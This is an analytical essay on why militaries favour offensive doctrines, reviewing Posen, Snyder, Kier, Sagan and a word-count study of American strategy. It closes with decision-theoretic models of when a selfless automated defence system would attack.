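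For a time, politicians such as Léon Gambetta and Charles de Freycinet kept the peace with the army. They persuaded it to accept three-year service, supported it on money and discipline, and agreed with it on war plans that mixed attack with defence. The Dreyfus affair ended this arrangement. The army had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason, and the struggle to clear him convinced republicans that the army answered to nobody. A new war minister, Louis André, chose commanders for their politics and limited officers' power to discipline. The government reduced service to two years and wanted a larger role for reservists in war plans. Officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison responded by reviving Gilbert's ideas in a more extreme form.

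In 1911 General Victor-Constant Michel, the commander-in-chief, proposed using reservists to hold a defensive line along the Belgian border. General Joffre used Grandmaison's arguments against the plan, secured Michel's dismissal and took his job. In 1913 France returned to three-year military service. The Germans did come through Belgium in 1914, so Michel had anticipated the enemy's plan better than his critics did. Officers who wanted above all to avoid surprise had good reason to support him.

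In Russia, the dispute was between generals. General Yuri Danilov of the general staff doubted that Russia could match Germany without much French help, and in 1910 he planned a purely defensive war. As the army recovered from its defeat by Japan, he came to favour an attack on Germany in East Prussia, to stop Germany from defeating France. General Mikhail Alekseyev, who was responsible for the Austrian front, expected to beat Austria-Hungary easily and wanted to attack there. Either plan made military sense on its own. But both men had powerful supporters and no civilian could choose between them, so Russia adopted both plans and sent too few troops to each front.

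Uncertainty appears only briefly in this story. Most regional commanders preferred Alekseyev's plan because it let them attack over flat ground. They complained that Danilov's defensive plan of 1910 had no clear objectives, and that his later plan required difficult manoeuvres against a well-prepared enemy. The complaint about objectives is close to Posen's idea that a defender doesn't know what he will have to do. Danilov's reason for turning from defence to attack was different. He was the more pessimistic of the two generals and thought Russia would lose the war if France fell. Kimminau reports that Scott Sagan and Jonathan Shimshoni have explained the offensives of 1914 by strategic and political pressures of this sort, without relying on any special military outlook.

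Snyder still thinks that armies in general will favour the offensive unless civilians keep control. If so, the uncertainty of combat would put constant pressure on armies to plan offensives, and politics would determine whether they did. This may be right, but comparing armies can hardly confirm it, because the pressure is supposed to exist even in armies that planned to defend.

There are also fewer independent cases than it seems. Snyder points out that general staffs read the same books and copied the armies they respected, so an offensive doctrine in one country made offensive doctrines more likely in others. The French and Russian plans of 1914 were partly responses to the German one, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence of what an army would choose on its own.

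### Kier's objection

Posen and Snyder both expect armed forces to favour the offensive partly because attacking brings them autonomy, money and prestige. The political scientist Elizabeth Kier, who studied the British and French armies between the wars, argued that a defensive doctrine can bring the same benefits. A chain of border fortresses needs a large budget, and the officers who run it can be as independent and as proud of their work as any tank commander. If she is right, nobody can deduce an army's preference from its interests alone.

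Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, summarizes Kier's alternative. Civilians often make decisions about the army with domestic politics in mind, because they care who controls armed power inside the country. In interwar France, the Right wanted a professional army and the Left wanted a conscript army, each as a guard against the other. The army then interpreted these decisions through its culture, by which Kier means its shared beliefs about how armies work. In 1928 France reduced compulsory service to one year. French officers didn't believe that one-year conscripts could carry out an attack, so they prepared to defend.

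French officers had held much the same belief before 1914, when they were still arguing for longer service and an offensive doctrine supported their case. After 1928 they had lost that argument, and the same belief led them to adopt a defensive doctrine. The uncertainty of combat does not easily explain this reversal, because combat had not become less uncertain in between.

Posen could reply that short-service conscripts are hard to predict, so an army that depends on them has more reason to keep battle simple and under central control. On this view, French officers in the 1930s did want to reduce uncertainty, but their greatest uncertainty was about their own soldiers, and defending was the best way to reduce it. He could also argue that the politicians who shortened the term of service were intervening in doctrine, whether or not they meant to, and that he had always expected civilian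 intervention to restrain an army's preference for the offensive.

Both replies are partly convincing, but the first gives up part of the original argument. If uncertainty can lead an army to attack in one decade and defend in another, it explains why the army wants control but not why it would prefer the offensive. The second reply has the problem that Kimminau found in Posen's own cases, since almost any defensive doctrine will have some civilian decision behind it.

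Miller, who studies the American army, doubts that Kier's explanation applies to it. The United States has no feudal past and no dangerous neighbours, and its two main parties have held similar views on what the army is for. American politicians have seldom had to worry, as French ones did, about whether the army would side with their opponents. If Kier and Miller are both right, the sources of doctrine differ between countries, so a general claim about armed forces needs evidence from many countries.

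### Counting words in American strategy

Kimminau tried to measure how offensive soldiers and civilians were, instead of inferring it from a few cases. He collected American writing and testimony on strategy from 1995 to 2000 and divided it into 4,131 passages of about 300 words each. They came from four places:

- essays that students at the air force's staff college wrote on a set problem
- statements of doctrine, which for the military meant service manuals and for civilians meant documents such as the president's National Security Strategy
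- arguments about the 1999 war in Kosovo
- arguments about national missile defence, a proposed shield against long-range missiles

A computer scored each passage for offensiveness by its vocabulary. Words such as "destroy" and "annihilate" raised the score, and words that suggested standing still or waiting for the enemy, such as "block", "protect" and "await", lowered it. The computer also scored uncertainty by counting words about alternatives, such as "if" and "choice", and words about probability, such as "chance" and "possible", which had about twice the weight. Three people coded a sample of passages by hand, and Kimminau used their judgements to set the formulas.

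The table shows which group scored higher. The *F* value compares the gap between military and civilian authors with the variation within each group, and a larger value is harder to explain by chance. The percentages, calculated from Kimminau's *F* values, give the share of the total variation among passages that is associated with whether the author was military or civilian.

| Passages | Number | More offensive | More uncertain |
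|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1,058 | No clear difference (*F* = 1.2) | No clear difference |
| Doctrine | 1,791 | Military (*F* = 176.9; 9.0%) | Military (*F* = 55.2; 3.0%) |
| Kosovo | 752 | Military (*F* = 17.2; 2.2%) | No clear difference |
| Missile defence | 530 | Civilians (*F* = 18.2; 3.3%) | Civilians (*F* = 33.0; 5.9%) |
| All passages | 4,131 | Military (*F* = 143.5; 3.4%) | No clear difference |
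| On whether to act | 1,179 | Civilians (*F* = 33.1; 2.7%) | Civilians (*F* = 7.2; 0.6%) |
| On how to act | 2,952 | Military (*F* = 261.3; 8.1%) | Military (*F* = 42.1; 1.4%) |

Military passages were more offensive overall than civilian ones, as Posen and Snyder would expect, but most of the variation was unrelated to this difference. The average passage from each group was slightly defensive. Among the 1,643 passages that scored as offensive, the military ones averaged 0.72 and the civilian ones 0.44. The *F* values probably overstate the certainty of these results because they are calculated as if every passage were independent. One army field manual seems to have supplied more than 200 passages, and passages from the same manual resemble one another.

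The only large gap between soldiers and civilians was in doctrine, where their documents also differed most in subject. A field manual tells units how to fight. The National Security Strategy covers trade, diplomacy and democracy as well as war, so it would contain fewer words like "destroy" even if soldiers had written it. Kimminau recognizes that the two groups' different functions could explain the gap.

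The essays are the best-matched comparison in the study, because soldiers and civilians were answering the same kind of question. The gap between the two groups was no longer significant in the essays (*p* = 0.28), which gives no support to the idea that soldiers favor the offensive more than civilians do. This isn't conclusive either, because the civilians at the staff college worked for the Department of Defense and may have thought much like officers, and the only other civilian essays came from a small group of graduate students.

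On missile defence, the military was much more defensive than civilians, the reverse of the usual result. The army was the most extreme of the services, but its view came from a single general. To find enough military statements, Kimminau counted men who had run the government's missile defence office as representatives of their services. People whose job is to stop missiles will use words like "protect" and "block" whatever they think about attacking.

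Civilians were also more offensive than soldiers on whether to act at all, while soldiers were more offensive on how to act. Missile defence supplied 530 of the 1,179 passages on whether to act, so the two reversals are partly the same finding. Building a missile shield is also different from starting a war. But other research points the same way. Kimminau cites Richard Betts, who found that American officers advising in Cold War crises pressed harder over how to use force than over whether to use it. Kimminau also cites a 1989 article by David Petraeus, then an army officer, who found that civilians could be much more aggressive than soldiers about going to war.

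These results fit the narrower claim that American officers have not been especially eager to start wars, but want to fight offensively once their government has decided to fight. This is compatible with Posen's argument, which is about how a force prefers to fight. It gives less support to Sagan's suggestion, as Miller summarizes it, that officers are habitual pessimists who may recommend striking too soon.

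### What the correlation with uncertainty can show

Military doctrine was both more offensive and more uncertain than civilian doctrine, which may support Posen's explanation. The rest of the table mostly seems to fit this explanation too. On missile defence, whether to act and how to act, the more offensive group also expressed more uncertainty. Kosovo is an exception, because soldiers were more offensive there without being more uncertain.

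But expressing uncertainty is different from wanting to get rid of it. One of the highest uncertainty scores, 10.8, went to a passage in a Marine Corps manual that calls war "intrinsically unpredictable" and advises marines to learn to fight well despite that. Accepting uncertainty in this way is nearly the opposite of attacking to remove it. Kimminau separates the claim that organizations try to reduce uncertainty from the claim he tested, that soldiers ignore it in their strategy. His results are good evidence against the second claim, at least for doctrine.

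Soldiers were more offensive and more uncertain than civilians, but among the services, the more offensive ones were less uncertain. The air force and the navy were the most offensive, followed by the army and the Marine Corps, with civilians last. Yet the army and the Marine Corps expressed more uncertainty than the air force and the navy. In doctrine, the air force averaged 1.28 on the uncertainty score and the other services 1.65. Perhaps airmen and sailors feel more certain because they expect to attack from a distance with advanced weapons. If so, their confidence may be a result of an offensive doctrine or a reason for holding one, and the scores would be the same either way.

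Kimminau suggests another explanation for the overall pattern. People may write in more detail about decisions they are responsible for, and so use more words about both force and uncertainty. Soldiers are responsible for deciding how to fight, and civilians for deciding whether to fight, and each group scored higher on both measures when it wrote about its own job. Responsibility would then produce the correlation without either attitude causing the other.

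Averages for whole groups also don't show whether the same writers used language about both uncertainty and offense. A manual might discuss the unpredictability of war in one chapter and destroying the enemy in another without connecting them. A better test would give officers situations that differed only in how much the commander knew about the enemy, and see whether they recommended attack more often when he knew less. The word counts can show that American officers used more language about offense than civilians in some settings, but not that uncertainty was the cause.

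### The American army and the Active Defense

The American army's dislike of General DePuy's doctrine is a natural place to look for the missing motive, because the army tried a defensive doctrine and then gave it up. DePuy's ideas appeared in the 1976 edition of *Operations*, the army's main doctrinal manual. According to Long, the doctrine had defenders trade ground for time, and soldiers called it the Active Defense, although the manual covered much more than defence. In 1982 the army replaced it with AirLand Battle, which stressed manoeuvre and combined ground forces with aircraft to strike deep behind the enemy's front.

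Long argues that the army's own preferences explain the change. Between 1976 and 1982, he says, technology, the Soviet threat and American strategy stayed basically the same. The army had never fought using the Active Defense, so the doctrine had not failed in war either. In his account, outside pressures forced the army to accept a doctrine it disliked in 1976, and in the early Reagan years it was able to return to one that suited it. He concedes that American strategy was becoming more global, with more emphasis on sending troops to distant crises, and that this accompanied the more offensive doctrine. This weakens his claim that conditions outside the army stayed basically the same.

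If the army preferred AirLand Battle, it might still have done so to reduce uncertainty. The Active Defense left the initiative to the Soviet army, and officers who wanted to impose their own plan would have welcomed a doctrine that promised to disrupt the Soviet plan. But AirLand Battle was probably harder to carry out than the Active Defense, which the army's planners had worked out methodically. More could go wrong with AirLand Battle because it required ground and air forces to cooperate over great distances, using new radios and better command systems.

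The army's interest in funding doesn't settle the question either. Long notes that the army used the Active Defense to justify the Abrams tank, the Bradley fighting vehicle, the Apache helicopter and a new rocket launcher, which supports Kier's point that a defensive doctrine can serve an army's budget well. AirLand Battle kept these weapons and justified more, including longer-range missiles and an airborne radar to find targets for them. An officer who cared only about equipment would have had a reason to prefer AirLand Battle, but little reason to dislike the Active Defense as much as many officers did.

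Culture may explain the dislike better. Analysts whom Long cites credited AirLand Battle with restoring the army's aggressive, warrior spirit, which suggests that officers had found the earlier doctrine demeaning. The debate in the army's journal *Military Review*, where captains argued openly with generals, should help to separate these motives. Complaints that the Active Defense left too much to the enemy would support Posen, while complaints that it was no way for soldiers to fight would support a cultural explanation. Some critics may have objected only because they thought the Active Defense would lose.

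Miller studied the army's doctrine across the twentieth century, when it changed at least a dozen times, and found that foreign threats explain much of the change, especially in the first half of the Cold War. Later, he argues, the army used doctrine to insulate itself from uncertain defence policy. The uncertainty now came from politicians, who might ask for counterinsurgency one year and peacekeeping the next. An army could protect itself from these shifts by concentrating on a large conventional war, but a defensive doctrine would allow this as easily as an offensive one.

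By 1991 the Soviet army was withdrawing from Eastern Europe, and American policy there aimed to limit both sides' ability to attack. Long observed that the U.S. Army was still preparing a new edition of its manual that would emphasize the offensive even more. If fear of a sudden Soviet attack had been the main reason for AirLand Battle, the army should have become more willing to defend as that danger faded. But its officers may have felt more uncertain than before, because they no longer knew whom they would fight next.

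## How much of the motive depends on self-interest

The American generals who kept an offensive doctrine after the Cold War may have wanted predictable battles, but they may also have wanted to protect their budgets or their standing. Officers usually have several of these motives at once, and any of them could lead to the same doctrine. The motives are easier to tell apart if we ask what a force would do if it had only one of them.

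| If the real cause were | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Autonomy from civilians | Officers prefer plans that outsiders can't follow, hide them from their own government, and accept a defensive doctrine if it keeps ministers away |
| Larger budgets | The preference follows the money, and disappears when attack and defence would bring in the same amount |
| Prestige | Officers prefer admired roles, even when a duller one would be better funded or more predictable |
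| A belief that war is coming and is better fought now | Pressure to attack is greatest while a rival is catching up, and disappears when time favours one's own side |
| Uncertainty reduction | The preference grows as the enemy becomes harder to read, and the force defends when defending is more predictable |

### Autonomy, money and prestige

Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, accepts that armed forces look after their own size, wealth, autonomy and prestige, but he rejects the old idea that this makes them want war. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that officers want war because it enlarges armies and brings promotions, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1919 that professional armies need wars to justify their existence. Van Evera finds no evidence that armed forces benefit from war or think they do, and he cites a tsarist officer who complained that war "spoils the armies".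 He argues that they benefit when civilians think their country may need a lot of force, so they exaggerate foreign threats and make conquest look easier than it is. People who believe these claims also find attack more attractive. An army could come to favour the offensive in this way even if its officers disliked fighting and had no trouble predicting battles.

Autonomy is harder to separate from predictability. According to Miller, Snyder thinks armies choose elaborate offensive doctrines partly because civilians who can't understand them won't meddle. But a staff that only wanted to avoid improvising would write an elaborate plan too. Whom the officers hide the plan from is one clue to their motive. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers in the Cold War, tried hard to keep its nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon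 officials. Secrecy toward Moscow makes a plan harder to counter. Also hiding it from the Pentagon stops civilians from altering it, but doesn't make the Soviet response any easier to foresee.

In the mid-1950s the same command planned to move its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the danger, but the command's officers resisted. He says the officers feared interference in their operations and embarrassment before Congress. The analysts succeeded only by going around the officers to senior air force leaders.

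Officers who mainly feared surprise should have welcomed the RAND study. Sagan gives another reason they might not have: officers who expect to strike first see little need to protect their weapons from attack. Such officers would still be trying to reduce uncertainty, but by taking the initiative instead of protecting their weapons. Posen adds that in the 1950s the air force derided plans for concrete bomber shelters as "Maginot-Line-thinking", which sounds more like pride than calculation.

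The American navy opposed its first missile submarines for reasons of both money and pride. In the early 1950s, senior officers worried that missiles would take funds from traditional programmes, and they wanted Strategic Air Command to pay. Even submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines were for sinking ships with torpedoes. Neither objection was about making war predictable, and neither reflected a preference for attack, since torpedoes and missiles are both weapons of attack.

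The end of the Cold War tested whether officers cared more about the size of their forces or their established way of fighting. As Fay recounts, General Colin Powell proposed to shrink the American armed forces by 25 per cent while leaving their structure and doctrine alone. Service leaders balked at first, but then accepted the cut to avoid more fundamental changes. If size had been all that mattered, they would have had little reason to protect the doctrine. Their choice is as consistent with an attachment to familiar roles as with a desire for stable routines.

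### Better now than later

In a preventive war, a state attacks a rival now because it expects to do worse in a later war, once the rival has grown stronger. Military Strategy Magazine describes the aim of such a war as seizing the initiative and beating back the rival's rise. Reducing uncertainty is a different reason to seize the initiative, since a general who knew exactly how many bombs his rival would have in five years might be more inclined to preventive war than one who had to guess.

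Sagan argued in 1994 that officers are more inclined to preventive war than civilians, and his revised account in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* gives five reasons. Officers more often think that war is bound to come eventually. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, attributes this belief both to the kind of people who join and to their training. Officers also learn to define victory as the defeat of enemy forces, with less regard for its moral and diplomatic consequences. They favour offensive doctrines, for much the same reasons that Posen gives. They plan for the immediate war before they think about the peace afterwards, and they regard managing that peace as the politicians' job.

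None of these reasons depends on promotion or money. Only the preference for offensive doctrines has much to do with predictability, and the rest concern what officers believe and which consequences they consider their responsibility.

American officers repeatedly argued for preventive war in the early Cold War. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the air force, warned the other service chiefs that once the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, American survival would depend on the "whims of a small group of proven barbarians". His complaint was partly about uncertainty, because nobody in Washington could predict or control what the Soviet leaders would choose. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, relied more on timing. He told the National Security Council in November 1954 that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if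 it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

President Eisenhower rejected the idea. He doubted that war was inevitable, and he considered the harm that the officers left out of their definition of victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, civilians with no military career to advance, both called for preventive war during Truman's presidency, as officers did. Sagan replies that officers were the main and most persistent advocates inside the government. But he also reports that Truman's senior military and civilian advisers agreed in November 1950 that the United States should not use the atomic bomb in Korea, so the difference between officers and civilians was specifically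 about preventive war.

India provides a later and more disputed example. In late 1986 its army began an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan put its forces on alert, and the two countries came close to war. Most accounts treat the crisis as a misunderstanding. Sagan argues that the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped to provoke Pakistan into a response that would justify destroying its nuclear programme. His evidence includes the word of one of Sundarji's associates and the memoirs of another general, who wrote that the prime minister didn't know of the plan. If Sagan is right, Sundarji deliberately started an unpredictable crisis because he thought Pakistan would be more dangerous later. A commander who mainly wanted predictability would have been unlikely to do that.

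Van Evera doubts that officers in general are more warlike than civilians. In his rough count, Israeli officers pressed for war in 1956 and 1967, but German and Italian generals tried to restrain Hitler and Mussolini. His count leaves out Germany and several other countries before 1914, and Japan before 1941. Officers there did push for war, but he thinks they may have come to believe the propaganda they had fed to civilians, which he calls "blowback". Leaving these countries out removes many of the cases that count against him, and he offers blowback only as a likely explanation. If he is right about those cases, though, a belief that officers spread to win money and prestige can later persuade people who have no such motive.

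### Three ways to want predictability

Even the wish to reduce uncertainty could be selfish. Posen contrasts two schools of organization theory. The "structural" school sees an organization as a way to pursue a purpose rationally and on a large scale. The "human relations" school starts with the members, who also want money, power or good company. On the second view, a colonel might make his part of the army predictable for his own comfort, even if the army as a whole suffered.

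Posen uses both schools, but he derives most of an army's uncertainty from its purpose. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, commitment to a purpose and to pursuing it rationally makes "uncertainty of any kind an enemy". An army of selfless officers would still face an enemy who hides his plans, and it would get little realistic practice. Posen also derives part of the desire for autonomy from purpose. An organization can't plan well if politicians keep intervening for their own reasons, so an officer who resists a minister may be thinking only of the mission.

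A force might value predictability for at least three reasons, and they lead to different choices. Suppose a staff has to protect a province. If it attacks, everything will probably run to timetable, and the chance of saving the province is 70 per cent. If it defends, nobody can say how the fighting will go, but the chance is 80 per cent.

If the staff values predictability because it raises the chance of success, it will defend, since here the unpredictable option has the better odds.

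If planners value predictability because it saves them effort, they may prefer to attack. This is close to Snyder's point that an offensive plan requires the least improvisation. Sagan notes that organizations often accept the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Saving effort can be lazy, but it can also be sensible when a staff has only a week to prepare and may do better with a simple plan that it has time to check. If effort is the reason, the preference for attack should weaken when the staff gets more time, more people or better computers.

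If the staff wants predictability for its own sake, it will attack even when it has plenty of time and knows the odds. To an outsider, this could look like what Carter calls a cult of the offensive, in which a force believes in attack so strongly that it no longer evaluates its doctrine objectively. But such a force would reject the figure of 70 per cent, while a staff that simply disliked uncertainty could accept it and attack anyway.

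Some behaviour that looks like a taste for certainty has a practical explanation. The MIT notes suggest that an army about to go to war may prefer a poor doctrine that everyone accepts to no doctrine at all, because troops who share a plan are more likely to hold together in their first battle. Predictability is valuable here because it helps the army win.

Posen derives the motive to reduce uncertainty from an organization's purpose, which best supports the first reason, that predictability helps a force succeed. But a force with that reason would not always prefer attack.

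### A force with no careers, budget or pride

Suppose a government gives software control of several thousand drones, guns, radar stations and supply vehicles. The software's only mission is to keep an enemy army out of a province for a year. It has no career and takes no pride in its work. It can't enlarge its budget, and it protects its own machines only as far as the mission requires.

The software would not be motivated by promotion, budget or prestige. It would still have reason to seek more radars if they helped keep the enemy out, and to appear formidable, because that might deter the enemy from attacking. But it would gain nothing from attacking as such.

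Without self-interest, the reason for wanting autonomy changes. A minister who sends half the drones to another front makes the software's mission harder, much as Churchill's requests for fighters made Dowding's job harder in 1940. The software would then have a reason to object, unless its mission included obeying the minister. This desire for autonomy would favour attack only if ministers found it harder to interfere with an attack than with a defence.

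The reasoning behind preventive war changes too. The software did not choose a military career because it expected war, but it can still calculate that the enemy will be stronger in the autumn than in the spring. If it has to hold the province for only one year, it has no reason to care how strong the enemy will be in five, but it would have a reason if the mission were open-ended.

The narrow view of victory that Sagan finds in officers could be even narrower in the software. Eisenhower's question about what to do with a ruined country would not affect its decisions unless someone had made that question part of the mission. The software might also lack a restraint that officers have. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* raises the possibility that officers are cautious because civilian leaders can punish them for botched adventures. If so, self-interest restrains officers, and removing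 it could make a force more willing to attack. However, *How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* argues that strong civilian control can promote the use of force under some conditions by making it seem legitimate.

An army of drones would still need routines and coordination. Drones must avoid hitting one another, and they need fuel and ammunition in the right place. If the enemy jams their radios, each has to act on a plan that the others share. But these routines would be much easier to change. A human army has to retrain its soldiers, while software could send out new instructions overnight and store a separate drill for every road the enemy might take. An automated army would therefore have less need to force the enemy into one standard scenario.

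The lack of practice in real war also remains. The MIT notes say there is virtually no reliable way to simulate combat, and that exercises with a full corps of two or three divisions are so expensive that armies almost never hold them. Machines would remove one obstacle, because a government can accept losing drones in training more easily than losing soldiers. But the software still couldn't practise against the real enemy. After a million simulated battles, it might be very good at predicting the simulated enemy but barely able to predict the real one. Attacking would at least let it begin with the operation it had tested most.

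An AI planner wouldn't get tired, but its capacity to calculate would still be limited. If the enemy has three possible responses at each step, thirty steps give more than 200 trillion possible sequences. Software can examine far more of them than a human staff can, but in a long campaign it would still have to simplify.

Fear also disappears, so there is less need for a doctrine that holds frightened people together. A preference for certainty would disappear too, unless someone built it into the software or the software learned it from people. If developers trained the software on officers' manuals and war plans, it could learn that good commanders attack, even though it had none of the interests that may have shaped that advice. This would be the kind of blowback Van Evera describes, except that the ideas would be adopted by software instead of people.

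### Whether anything distinctive survives

A sceptic could say that only ordinary good judgement is left of the uncertainty motive. The software compares its options and picks the one most likely to keep the enemy out. If defending has an 80 per cent chance of success, that figure already reflects what the software doesn't know about the enemy, so it has no reason to count the uncertainty again. It will attack when attacking gives better odds, and otherwise scout, fortify or wait. Its choices will vary with the ground, the weapons and the opponent, as any competent commander's would.

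The sceptic can also point out that Posen and Snyder's argument assumes that forces have only a few rehearsed routines, whereas software could store thousands. Machines that attack would also have to cross unfamiliar ground, just as attacking armies do.

This is a strong case. It seems right about the wish to save effort and the taste for certainty, neither of which survives in a recognizable form, but it is less convincing about routines. Any large force that has never fought, and whose units may lose contact with one another, is likely to do better when it can choose how the fighting starts. That advantage could recur across many missions and enemies even if no one wanted predictability for its own sake, and it would give even a selfless force a reason to attack.

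Other considerations could outweigh this reason, and its strength would vary greatly. Moving first could be worth a lot if the enemy can jam every radio within an hour and has a dozen roads to choose from, but the software would gain very little by leaving its prepared positions if the radios are secure and there is only one road.

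## When pursuing a mission favours predictability or attack

The software that must keep an enemy out of a province is a mission optimizer, so it favours predictability only where that helps the mission. A few calculations with invented numbers show when pursuing the mission would lead it to attack.

### Missions with a pass mark

Suppose one plan will certainly earn 50 points, such as tonnes delivered or villages held, and another will earn 30 or 70 with equal probability. Both plans average 50, so if every point is worth the same, a mission optimizer has no reason to prefer either. If it valued predictability even slightly for its own sake, it would choose the certain plan.

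Now suppose that all that counts is reaching a minimum, as with the besieged town's 50 tonnes of food. The gamble succeeds half the time whether the minimum is 40 or 60, while the certain plan always succeeds at 40 and always fails at 60. Economists call an agent risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and risk-seeking if it prefers the gamble. The mission optimizer looks risk-averse when the minimum is 40 and risk-seeking when it is 60, but it is maximizing its chance of success in both cases.

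Mathematicians have studied a similar problem, in which a gambler must turn a small sum into a larger one by betting at even money. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when his chance of winning each bet is below one half, he does best with bold play. This means staking everything he has each time, or just enough to reach his target if that is less. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, also give the rule for favourable odds, which is to stake the minimum each time. For a gambler who has 10 coins and needs 20, the chances of reaching the target are:

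| Chance of winning each bet | Staking everything at once | Staking one coin at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98.3% |

When the odds are bad, cautious play is very predictable, because it almost certainly ends in ruin. Its result carries only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, while the result of the single large bet carries 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two outcomes. A mission optimizer would choose the large bet anyway. When the odds are good, small bets are both more predictable and more successful. By analogy, an army has a reason to seek one big battle if it expects to lose a long series of small engagements, and to avoid one if it expects to win them.

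A deadline can make a gambler bet more boldly even when the odds favour him. In one of Ekhad and Zeilberger's examples, a gambler has 100 dollars, needs 200 and has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. Staking a dollar at a time makes him virtually certain to succeed but takes 500 bets on average. Staking about a tenth of his money each time succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time and takes about 45 bets. If he has time for only one bet, he has to stake everything and accept a 40 per cent chance of ruin. Similarly, a commander who must take a city before winter may have to risk a battle that he could avoid if he had two years.

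Similar reasoning applies when the gambler has to place all his bets together. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (2020) contains a proof that if each bet has at most an even chance and he needs more than half of the largest possible return, he should put everything on one bet. For example, an army might split into three equal forces and need two of them to break through. If each attack has a 40 per cent chance, the plan works 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 40 per cent chance of a single concentrated attack. If each has a 60 per cent chance, splitting works 65 per cent of the time and is better. (Concentration would normally improve the odds of the attack itself, which this example ignores.)

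Bold play isn't always the best strategy when the odds are bad. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg (2018) shows that another strategy can do better when the casino limits the size of a bet, and cites a proof by Dubins that this can also happen when the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has left. The second exception matters more for war, since an army that has lost half its tanks usually has worse odds in the next battle.

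### Gambling to stay in power

Political scientists say a leader is gambling for resurrection when he starts or prolongs a war because only a great success can keep him in office. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace the problem to hidden information, since a leader knows much more about a foreign intervention than the citizens who must judge him. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader can have a reason to gamble even if nothing is hidden and he has no taste for risk.

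In Goemans and Fey's model, a leader keeps office if more than half of a group of supporters back him, and each supporter is more likely to back him the better the war goes. Suppose there are 200 supporters, each 40 per cent likely to back him. By their formula, he has about an 8 per cent chance of keeping office. A risky offensive that would change the 40 per cent to either 30 or 50, with equal probability, raises his chance to about 25 per cent. If each supporter is instead 60 per cent likely to back him, an equally large gamble lowers his chance of keeping office from 92 per cent to 75.

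Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. German leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war. But they thought they were losing, and an Austro-Hungarian diplomat summarized their reasoning as "Time is against us and favours the Entente". They needed gains large enough to reward the working classes without political reform, and believed a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders knew the submarine campaign was likely, but they expected to win eventually and wouldn't offer terms that might have prevented it.

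The minimum here was what the regime needed to survive. A German government that cared only about the welfare of Germans might have accepted a disappointing peace, so the case is mainly evidence about self-interest. But a selfless force would face the same calculation if its orders set a minimum it could no longer reach safely, and it might also launch the submarines.

A high minimum favours gambles, which need not be attacks. Goemans and Fey give the example of stripping troops from one part of the front to break through on another, but a commander can also gamble while defending, by letting the enemy advance into a trap. The software assigned to hold a province already meets its minimum, so the minimum favours caution. If it lost the province and had orders to retake it within the year, the minimum would favour risk, and probably attack.

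### When danger justifies striking first

Suppose the software is deciding whether to attack an enemy who may or may not be about to attack. Four numbers matter:

- *a* is the chance that the mission succeeds if the software attacks first
- *s* is the chance that it succeeds if the enemy attacks first
- *v* is the chance that it succeeds if neither side attacks
- *q* is the probability that the enemy will attack if the software waits

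Peace is best and being attacked is worst, so *v* > *a* > *s*. Attacking gives a success probability of *a*. Waiting gives (1 − *q*)*v* + *qs*. Attacking is therefore better when

*q* > (*v* − *a*) / (*v* − *s*)

The numerator is what the software loses by attacking an enemy that would not have attacked. The denominator is the difference between being left in peace and being attacked. With *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.9, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

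| Chance of enemy attack | Success if it waits | Success if it attacks | Gain from attacking | Uncertainty about the enemy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0 |

The gain from attacking rises steadily with the chance of an enemy attack, but uncertainty about the enemy rises and then falls. The software is equally uncertain at 0.25 and 0.75, yet it should wait in one case and attack in the other. It has most to gain from attacking when it knows for sure that the enemy is coming. Danger is what justifies the strike in this example, and uncertainty about the enemy's decision does not. (The threshold falls where uncertainty peaks only because of the numbers chosen. If attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the threshold would be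 about 0.17.)

Doubt about the probability itself makes no difference to the choice either. If one intelligence report gives the chance of attack as 20 per cent, another gives it as 60, and the software trusts them equally, it should act as if both had said 40. The doubt would matter only if the software could find out which report was right.

Posen's argument can still affect the calculation through *a* and *s*. Being surprised lowers *s*, and carrying out a rehearsed plan may raise *a*, both of which lower the threshold. Uncertainty can therefore make a selfless force more willing to attack, but only insofar as it makes defeat more likely. Shelters or spare radios that raised *s* from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 0.75, even if the enemy remained just as hard to predict.

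The assumption that peace is better than attacking is usually reasonable. *Rationalist explanations for war* (2009), an article by the political scientist James Fearon that first appeared in 1995, argues that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a damaging fight. But a mission can be narrower than a state's interests. If the software is ordered to capture a town that the enemy will never give up, *v* is close to zero, and the software should attack even if it is sure the enemy does not plan to attack.

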